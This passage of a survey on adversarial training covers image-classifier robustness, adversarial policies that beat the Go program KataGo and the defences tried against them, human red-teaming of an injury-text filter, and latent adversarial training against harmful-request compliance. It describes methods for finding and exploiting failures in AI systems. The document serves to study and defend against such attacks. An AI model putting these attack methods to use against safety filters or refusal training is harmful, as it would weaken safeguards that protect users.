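- On a clean image, the robust classifier makes a mistake, giving a wrong class 0.40 and the correct one 0.35. The ordinary classifier gives the correct class 0.99. The correct class now gets about 0.54 and the wrong one at most 0.28.

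The combination works here because the robust classifier is confident when it classifies an attacked image correctly and unsure when it misclassifies a clean one. If it made confident mistakes on clean images, the ordinary classifier could not correct them at this weighting. MixedNUTS adjusts the classifiers' outputs before combining them. It needs no further training, but it has to run both networks.

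*Robust Alignment*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), changes the training instead. The researchers picked out CIFAR-10 training images on which an attack could fool the network with a tenth of the usual budget. Training with a weaker attack on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

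Their method therefore makes smaller changes to the images close to a boundary. It also adds a consistency term. The program makes two randomly altered copies of an image, x₁ and x₂, and attacks each to get x₁′ and x₂′. Training then encourages

f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′) ≈ λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂),

where λ sets the proportions of the blend. The network's output should thus change gradually between the two images, instead of staying the same everywhere and then jumping at a boundary.

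Compared with PGD training, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. A larger network's clean accuracy stayed at about 87.5%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. Most of the loss in clean accuracy remains. Bunzel lists an ordinary ResNet-18 at 93.0%, more than nine points above the 83.7% reached here.

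### When accuracy rises and when it falls

Most of the accuracy gains on photographs came from training on clean images together with adversarial images that had small changes of 1/255 to 8/255. The large losses came from training mainly on adversarial images with changes of standard size or larger. The studies also used different networks and training methods, so only direct comparisons can show which difference matters.

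Separate statistics have the clearest support. They were the only change between the last two columns of Xie and colleagues' table, and the ResNets' accuracy rose by 2.2 to 3.6 points.

**The size of ε** also matters, though how much depends on the network. With AdvProp, raising the training ε from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered the accuracy of the small EfficientNet-B0 from 77.6% to 77.1% but raised that of the large B7 from 85.0% to 85.2%. The stronger attacks also took more steps, so ε may not explain all of these changes. The effect is much greater at higher ε. In PGD training by Addepalli and colleagues, doubling ε to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

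**The amount of data** seems to have a modest effect on how much SMART helps. Comparing GLUE tasks can't establish this, because they differ in more than size, but Jiang and colleagues also trained on random subsets of a single collection of sentence pairs, using a version of BERT already trained on several tasks. Adding SMART raised accuracy by 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with all 549,367. On a smaller collection of science questions, the gain was between 0.2 and 0.4 points at every size, with no clear trend.

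*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) directly compares continuous and discrete changes to text, using models trained to judge whether reviews were positive. Changing the word vectors (continuous) improved ordinary accuracy more, while changing the words themselves (discrete) gave better robustness. Discrete changes can still improve ordinary performance, as they did for Niu and Bansal's dialogue system.

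There is little evidence on whether adversarial training still improves the ordinary accuracy of recent large models. FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4, but that of the stronger RoBERTa-large only from 88.5 to 88.8. On MNLI, it added 0.4 points for RoBERTa-large and 0.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge, which was already more accurate. AdvProp helped larger networks more, adding at most 0.4 points for those smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. This difference may arise because the image networks learned only from ImageNet, so the larger ones benefited more from protection against overfitting, while the language models had already learned from a huge amount of text.

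*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a team's entry in a logical reasoning contest. The team tried FreeLB on mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and the base model scored 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a simpler consistency penalty. The team used the simpler penalty for its larger model because FreeLB would have multiplied the training time. Even that larger model is much smaller than the models behind current chatbots, and the effect of adversarial training on their ordinary accuracy remains an open question.

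## From 2020: more data, larger models and cheaper training

PGD training can make a network much more robust on its training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used it to train a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified nearly all of its 50,000 training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly.

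### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple model in which each example is a list of d noisy numbers whose averages have opposite signs in the two classes. In an invented example, d is 10,000, every number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A program trained on a single labelled example can use that example as its list of weights. Its score on new examples favours the correct class by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost never wrong.

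However, the weights are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4.1, whereas without noise they would all have size 1. An attacker who can shift each of the 10,000 numbers by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1, or about 10,200, which eliminates the lead. Averaging four examples halves the noise and reduces the attacker's effect to about 5,400. The remaining lead of 4,600 is more than three times the typical variation, so the classifier is robust.

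This model needs about ε²√d examples for robustness when one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can achieve this robustness with far fewer.

The extra data are not always necessary. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered feature back to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

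More data may not close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen it.

### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because the test error rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does get worse in adversarial training. They repeated the MIT group's CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 8/255. The robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% soon after they first reduced the size of the training steps. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

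They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. At the same ε, the robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, matching the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test images, so the 43.2% is slightly optimistic. TRADES had also depended on early stopping, and its error was 50.6% when they trained it to the end. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the improvements claimed since the MIT paper. Changing the network's size did not prevent robust overfitting, and neither penalties on large weights nor standard data augmentation worked better than stopping early.

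### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network and updates it after every training step:

θ_avg ← τ·θ_avg + (1 − τ)·θ.

With τ = 0.995, the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 steps. Developers test and use the copy instead of the latest weights. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Averaging raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. Training took only 1% longer.

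In 2020 Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial weight perturbation. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a second maximisation inside the training objective. After attacking the images, the program looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further. It then trains the network to do well with those worse weights. The aim is a network whose robustness does not depend on exact weight values, which may also help it on new images.

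### Unlabelled and generated images

Collecting more labelled images is slow, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra images don't need labels from people. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of new images.
3. Train a robust network on both sets, using TRADES.

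The ordinary classifier is fragile, but it labels unaltered images well, which is all it has to do. Some wrong labels do little harm. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, if two-thirds of the labels are right, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones. The average still points in the correct direction but is a third as long as it would be if every label were right. Averaging over enough examples then makes the noise negligible.

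Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. This raised robust accuracy from 55.4% with TRADES alone to 62.5%. On SVHN, replacing the computer-generated labels with the true ones added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reported that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from labelled ones.

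The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from a diffusion model, an image generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. With 100 million of these images, robust accuracy reached 66.1%. The best earlier results were 57.1% without extra images and 65.9% with extra real ones.

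A generator can help even when it is trained on no new images. Gowal and colleagues argue that the generated images need to be varied and different from the originals, but need not look realistic. They fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry samples from it. Mixing one such sample with every four real images improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

Better generators helped much more. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), images from a diffusion model added 6.29 points, while images from two other kinds of generator added 1.55 and 1.07. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, EDM. With one million EDM images, a mid-sized network reached 63.35%, almost matching the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues had obtained with 100 million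 images from the older model. The EDM images also eliminated robust overfitting.

The table shows the main steps on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The networks differ in size, so the gains don't come only from the methods named. All the robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack except the one for self-training, which was measured with PGD and is probably a little too high.

| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
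|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | None | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Weight perturbation | None | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Larger network, 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 real | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Older diffusion model | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| EDM | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, so robust networks lose some of their clean accuracy because they have too little training data. Pan and Yao warn that hundreds of millions of generated images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. The generators in the last two rows were not trained on the test images, so could not have copied them. But the gains might be smaller on photographs less similar to CIFAR-10's training set.

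### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven versions of the generators. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two match. Their main formula for the loss under attack is equivalent to

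L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^s/D^β + E(1 + FID)^r,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the experiments determine the other constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The third is a floor that neither can lower, although better images can. The fitted floor was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect ones.

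Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations, compared with about 6·N·D for a language model. The best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. According to the formula, the best use of 100 times as much computation is to train a network about nine times as large on about eleven times as many images.

Wang and colleagues' best network had 267 million weights, too many for the computation they used, according to the formula. Following this advice, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million weights on more images. It scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than Wang and colleagues' network. A larger network trained with more computation reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

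The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans also reach about 90%, and that a network would need roughly 10^30 operations to match them. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

### People and the attacked images

The estimate of human performance comes from a small study. The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images. The three people then classified the originals.

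On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label or one person did so with high confidence. 727 images (about 7% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers found that these pictures clearly showed the wrong kind of object. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people would be 96.46%.

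Addepalli and colleagues had found that changes of 8/255 were invisible on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible if, as Gaziv and colleagues found, attacks on more robust networks also mislead people more. The standard test therefore becomes less fair as networks improve, because when an attack changes a picture's true class, the test counts a network as wrong for classifying the new picture correctly.

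The 90% figure for human accuracy is a rough estimate from a few people who knew the project. They misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, which is worse than usual, so some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The attacks were also designed to fool a network, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate people would be on images altered to fool humans.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

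The formula correctly predicted which network sizes would do best before anyone trained them. But the largest training run used a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate of 10^30 extrapolates to almost a billion times as many.

The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler curve with no floor to the same kind of data. For images with an FID of 1.76, this curve predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, while the main formula predicts that the loss cannot fall below 0.56 with any amount of computation. Experiments so far do not show which formula is right at that scale.

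All the networks were also WideResNets trained with the same method. The estimate of 10^30 therefore applies only to that combination, and a better network design or training method could change it by a large factor. The predicted plateau near 90% matches the human estimate, possibly because both are limited by images that no longer match their original label. The match may also be a coincidence, given how uncertain both numbers are.

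### Current records

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's 2026 survey is 75.28% at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Amini and colleagues got this result by applying MeanSparse, their 2024 method, to a network with the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one. The survey's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so newer networks may do better. For ImageNet at 4/255, Amini and colleagues reported 62.1% robust accuracy. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey average 46.7%.

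The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 31 points since the MIT group's network, which scores 44.0% under AutoAttack. An attacker with full knowledge of the best network could still make it misclassify about a quarter of the test images.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Much of the computation goes into the attacks. A typical method now runs ten PGD steps for every weight update, so each update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack step takes somewhat less computation than an ordinary training step because it needs no gradients for the weights.

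Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids separate attack steps by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the changes to the images, much as FreeLB does for text. It repeats each batch several times. With eight repeats, it goes through the dataset an eighth as often, so the total computation stays about the same as in ordinary training.

Fast adversarial training, introduced by Wong, Rice and Kolter in 2020, returns to FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget. It often works, but it can fail suddenly. When it fails, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few passes through the data, often within one, while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to defeat the training attack without becoming robust, a problem Tramèr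 and colleagues had seen in 2017. Robust overfitting is more gradual, with test accuracy under PGD falling by several points.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network after such a collapse. The network had been trained with FGSM at 8/255, and they tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. The network gave the right answer at the original image and close to where the training attack usually ended, but gave wrong answers in a region between them. PGD finds that region because it takes small steps.

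### Detecting and preventing the collapse

Teymourian and colleagues also proposed an early warning measure, PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the start of the attack and the loss gradient at the attacked image. The similarity stays high while the loss is close to linear and drops towards zero as the loss becomes sharply curved. In one run, PertAlign started to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. An older measure, GradAlign, provided an equally early warning but takes extra computation, whereas training already calculates almost everything needed for PertAlign.

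Their training method, SORA, uses the same information to choose the size of the attack step. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its signs, and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. The step size is

α* = α₀/(1 − v),  with v = p·g′/‖g‖₁,

up to a maximum of 16/255. If the gradient has not changed, v is 1 and the method takes the largest step. If v is 0.5, then with their setting of α₀ = 0.02 the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If v is 0, it is about 5/255. The formula comes from treating the loss along the attack direction as a parabola and stepping to its peak. To save time, SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches, and it gives each pixel value a random step between zero and α*.

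On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, so adjusting the step size made little difference. The adjustment mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images of tissue. The table shows results at 8/255 with settings that the researchers did not tune for each dataset. N-FGSM and AAER are earlier fast methods.

| Method | PathMNIST: clean, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean, AutoAttack |
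|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5%, 0.4% | 16.0%, 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9%, 1.9% | 49.4%, 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4%, 1.9% | 48.3%, 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9%, 35.5% | 57.3%, 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a lack of variety in the training attacks, but their own tests on PathMNIST suggest that the adaptive step matters much more than random variation. Removing the random choice of steps lowered accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step lowered it to 17.2%.

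Some images are more likely than others to trigger the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted each CIFAR-10 batch by the network's confidence in the right answer and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when high-confidence images received the larger budget, but using it on the lowest-confidence images could trigger catastrophic overfitting. The network already misclassified most of these images, so a strong attack taught it to rely on the pattern of the attack instead of the object.

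Zhao and colleagues then divided each batch into more groups and halved the budget for the group with the lowest confidence. This improved clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Their full method gives each image its own budget, between 4/255 and 12/255, and adjusts the training labels of misclassified images. It reached 59.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.4% for a leading earlier one-step method.

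### Fast methods compared on equal terms

Papers on fast training often use different networks and training schedules, so Pan and Yao compared more than 20 methods using the same ResNet-18, the same number of passes through the data, and no extra images. Nearly all the methods, including those in the table, used weight averaging. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
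|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 1,824 s |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 2,943 s |

The best fast methods came within half a point of PGD in well under half the time. ELLE's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across its three runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong, which the average doesn't show. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but scored only 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where LIET scored 19.9% and PGD 19.8%.

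Even plain FGSM kept 37.3% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that Pan and Yao saved the version of each network that did best under PGD on a separate set of images, which would discard any version from after a collapse. This precaution adds little computation to a fast method. Their comparison did not include SORA.

### Robustness to more than one norm

Robustness under one norm guarantees little robustness under another. A CIFAR-10 network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This is because a longer change could fall entirely on one pixel value and exceed 8/255 there. Conversely, a network that withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255, because a larger change to all 3,072 values would have an ℓ2 length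 above 0.5.

A defence can also rely on the exact shape of the attacker's budget. The rounding layer in Schmidt and colleagues' second model undoes any change smaller than 1, even if the attacker alters every feature. It does not protect a feature that the attacker changes by more than 1, and an ℓ2 attacker can make such changes by concentrating the whole budget on a few features.

Trained networks usually do better than these guarantees. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes was 71.1% accurate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Wang and colleagues' best network trained for that ℓ2 budget scored 84.9% under AutoAttack. The networks and attacks differ, so the gap of almost 14 points only roughly measures what specialised training adds.

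In 2019 Maini and colleagues, and separately Tramèr and Boneh, extended PGD training to several kinds of change at once. The simplest approach is to attack each image under every norm and train on the attack with the highest loss. Another is to train on the average loss over all the attacks. Training on the highest loss matches the goal of withstanding every attack, but each update uses only one norm per image. Either way, three norms require about three times as many attack steps as one.

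Training against several norms may also reduce accuracy at the usual budgets. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the network trained against three norms was about 12 points less accurate at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 than the one trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

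## From 2022: training Go programs and chatbots against adaptive attackers

Training against several norms still assumes that the defender can describe every permitted change in advance and use gradients to find the worst one. Neither assumption holds for a program that plays a board game or answers questions. An opponent in Go may make any legal move, and a chatbot's user can type anything. The attacker has no original input to stay close to, so the defender can't limit the attack to changes of size ε.

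Finding the worst case also becomes harder. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but a stone is either on the board or not. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and whether a move helps the attacker depends on all the moves that follow. Attackers therefore rely on trial and error, either training their own program or asking people to look for failures. Each search finds only some of the possible strategies, and a defence against those may fail against others.

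### Why Go should be easy to defend

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it also searches through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines, called visits, measures the amount of search.

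KataGo learned by playing against itself. This resembles adversarial training, because the opponent is always trying to win, and idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium in which no opponent can exploit the program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give three more reasons for optimism about robustness: KataGo plays far better than any person, the attacker can only make legal moves, and ordinary performance does not fundamentally conflict with robustness, since a perfect player would have both.

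### An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. They could send positions to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but they used neither its weights nor its gradients. The training worked as follows:

1. Start the attacking program with random weights and have it play against a fixed copy of KataGo.
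2. Let it look ahead by asking KataGo's own network how KataGo would reply.
3. Train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Begin with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or allow KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one chip working for one day), or 0.13% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

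When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a completely different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It works against the original KataGo too:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

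At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

This attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues, who had a higher estimate for KataGo, put it at 10%. The attacker is still weak at Go and loses to human amateurs, whereas KataGo beats professionals. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

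One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without help from any program, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading programs, but the attacking program transferred poorly, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The general idea therefore transferred much better than the exact moves the attacker had learned for KataGo.

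Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or left it open. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed sharply. Adversarial training later changed the activity of these channels, so they are probably involved in the mistake.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

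In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

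Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table gives results for attackers trained against each defended program. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker and the defender.

| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
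| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker in the top row gets KataGo to give up two stones that it could normally win back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocks the recapture. This attack does not use a ring. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives a marker on every move that the rule forbids. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which beat the May 2024 version of KataGo.

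The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained against, and it remained good at beating the earlier ones. However, the attacker from the final round won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

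The more important test used a new attacker that had not been used in the nine rounds. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, again with a ring. The attack took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 GPU-days added by the nine rounds. That is 5% of the defender's total compute, which includes KataGo's ordinary training.

With the defence in place, the new attacker won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% at that level. But the hardened program was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Real networks with limited training apparently face a trade-off between robustness and ordinary playing strength that a perfect player would not.

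For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings, so the defence tested whether they were the source of the weakness. The transformer played at the level of top professionals, but a ring attack beat it too. Most of the computation behind the 467% in the table had gone into training the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

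### Measuring robustness without a budget

With no ε to fix the test, Tseng and colleagues propose three other measures:

- **Human robustness.** A program has this if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better.
- **Training-compute robustness.** This is the amount of computation needed to train an opponent that beats the program.
- **Inference-compute robustness.** This is the program's ability to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more.

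All three defences failed on human robustness, since amateurs can easily learn to protect a ring. A defence can partly succeed on the other two measures. For example, after nine rounds, KataGo was much harder to beat with little compute when it searched at least 4,096 positions. The compute measured for an attack is only an upper limit on the compute needed, because somebody may find an attack that uses less.

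### Why the ring attack kept returning

The ring attacks look almost the same to people and are equally easy for them to counter, but KataGo learned to handle each version without learning the general principle. Reading systems had shown a similar weakness when they learned to ignore a distracting sentence only when it came at the end of a paragraph.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always faces a copy of itself may never meet a winning strategy that it would not choose itself. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, as might methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, which have worked for poker and the board game Stratego. A defence could also keep learning while the attacker does, whereas the attacks so far have all targeted a fixed program.

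More rounds of attack and defence might also work, since defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find varied failures would help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for game situations that an agent handles badly. It needs no gradients and does not train an opponent, but it does not find a complete strategy for reaching those situations.

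According to its training log, KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. The vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that this change alone removed the weakness. The log's strength ratings would not show whether it remains, because they come from games between KataGo networks.

### A text filter tested by people

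For text, the attacker can be a person. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a deliberately simple task. A language model added a sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. They treated every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe, as practice for systems where a single failure could be catastrophic.

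Ziegler and colleagues began with 166,210 labelled examples and then added three kinds of adversarial example in turn. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers kept the amount of training data constant by removing as many ordinary examples as they added each time.

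| | Before adversarial training | After all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often raters preferred the filtered story | 49.3% | 49.4% |

In the last row, 50% would mean that filtering made no difference to quality. Adversarial training therefore doubled the attackers' work without harming ordinary performance. The time attackers needed without the tool is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes after training.

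Doubling the work does not stop a determined attacker, who would still find about 92 failures in 40 hours with the tool, instead of 185. One researcher rated ten failures for each classifier without knowing which was which, and found the final classifier's somewhat less blatant. The worst failure for the original classifier mentioned that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father was dead. But the researchers later found more blatant failures by trying different approaches from the contractors', so part of the improvement may have reflected the contractors' habits.

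The ordinary test could not show whether adversarial training had made accidental failures rarer. With only two misses, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%, and even a large improvement could go unnoticed. Most of the reliability on ordinary text came from a strict threshold, which blocked any sentence the classifier scored above about 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted that September, the group said it had fallen short of its original goal, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury.

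### Adversarial training on internal activations

People are slow at finding failures, and Ziegler and colleagues did not manage to train a language model to do it. Searching directly for harmful text is also difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 words, and gradients only roughly indicate which word to change.

Latent adversarial training avoids this search by changing the numbers inside the network instead of the text. Let h(x) be the network's activations at some layer for the input x, and let g be the rest of the network. Training then solves

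minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

This is the min-max objective from image research, with the change δ moved to a hidden layer. If x is a harmful request, y can be a refusal. The attack searches for a small shift in the activations that makes the model comply, and training teaches the model to refuse despite that shift. Because activations vary continuously, a few gradient steps are enough to find the shift.

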